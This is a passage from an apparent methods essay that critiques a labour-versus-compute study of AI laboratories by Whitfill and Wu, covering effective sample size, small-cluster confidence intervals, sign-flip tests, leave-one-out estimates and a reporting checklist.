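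Whitfill and Wu have 27 yearly observations on four laboratories, but these are not 27 independent pieces of evidence. A laboratory with unusually good software tools in 2021 probably still had them in 2022, so the second year partly repeats the first. For an average over N laboratories with T years each, the equivalent number of independent observations is:

N · T / (1 + (T − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a laboratory's unexplained results in any two years. Four laboratories observed for seven years give 28 observations. These carry about as much information as 7 independent observations if ρ is 0.5, and 4.4 if ρ is 0.9. The formula is only a rough guide for a regression slope. Giving each laboratory its own constant doesn't remove the effect of slow changes, such as a gradual move from research to products.

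Whitfill and Wu cluster their standard errors by laboratory, which allows for any pattern of correlation within a laboratory. But clustering is reliable only with many clusters, and with four it often makes estimates look too precise. A common precaution is to use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of laboratories. A 95 per cent interval then extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

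Applied to their elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, with the larger standard errors that include simulated errors in the data, this gives:

based on total research compute: 2.58 ± 3.18 × 0.66, or 0.5 to 4.7

based on full-size experiments: −0.10 ± 3.18 × 0.42, or −1.4 to 1.2

Once we account for errors in the data, both intervals include 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements, so neither version supports a firm conclusion. With the smaller standard errors, the intervals are 1.5 to 3.7 and −0.7 to 0.5, which lie on opposite sides of 1 and would suggest opposite answers.

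Another approach avoids assumptions about the shape of the errors. Suppose an economist estimates the effect of research at each of four laboratories, and all four estimates are positive. If research had no effect and positive and negative errors were equally likely, the signs would be like four coin tosses. All four signs match in 2 of the 16 possible outcomes, so they would match by chance one time in eight.

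Resampling by laboratory uses the same idea. For each laboratory, it either keeps the signs of all the unexplained results or reverses them all, then recalculates the estimate. Four laboratories give 16 combinations. Keeping every sign reproduces the original estimate, and reversing every sign gives an estimate of the same size in the opposite direction, so at least 2 of the 16 results are as extreme as the original. The two-sided p-value therefore can't fall much below 2/16, or 0.125, however strong the effect or however many years of data the four laboratories provide, although counting ties differently can lower it a little. The minimum falls to 0.063 with five laboratories and 0.031 with six, so it takes six to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

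### Leaving out one laboratory

An economist with four laboratories can at least find out whether one of them drives the result, by leaving out each in turn and repeating the estimate. The staff figures from Zeki show how this works. The average logarithmic growth of research staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind is 0.61 a year, and dividing a threefold gain in efficiency by it gives an r of 1.8:

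| Laboratories included | r |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.8 |
| Without OpenAI | 1.9 |
| Without Anthropic | 2.4 |
| Without DeepMind | 1.4 |

No single laboratory determines whether r is above 1 in this calculation, though r would still fall if research effort included compute. The exact value of r is much less stable, and DeepMind and Anthropic shift it in opposite directions.

Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis for DeepMind alone, where their wage data are best, but leaving DeepMind out would be more informative because it supplies 11 of the laboratory-years. The published results allow a guess at the outcome for the version based on total research compute. The elasticity for all four laboratories is a weighted average of the elasticities within each one, and DeepMind's is 2.30, compared with 2.58 overall. If DeepMind accounts for half of the variation in relative prices, the other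 three average about 2.9. DeepMind is therefore not responsible for the high estimate. OpenAI probably influences it more than Anthropic or DeepSeek, for which Whitfill and Wu have only three and two years of data.

Leaving out a laboratory as a test can't show what a laboratory missing from the data would have added, and it doesn't remove the omitted laboratory's influence on the others. If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, dropping OpenAI from the regression still leaves the effects of that learning in DeepSeek's data, without identifying OpenAI as the source.

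### What a laboratory-based estimate should report

- The rule for choosing laboratories, the date at which it applies, and the estimate with and without those that closed, merged or stopped training large models.
- The growth of research staff, research compute and AI labour, each shown separately from the staff and compute that serve customers.
- Whether the progress and the research belong to the same laboratory or the same field, and how many researchers came from rivals.
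- Any change in how a laboratory records its revenue.
- Which effect the estimate measures (one laboratory expanding alone, all expanding together, or a transfer between them), and the assumed value of b.
- The number of laboratories alongside the number of observations, with an interval that allows for how few there are.
- The estimate with each laboratory left out in turn.
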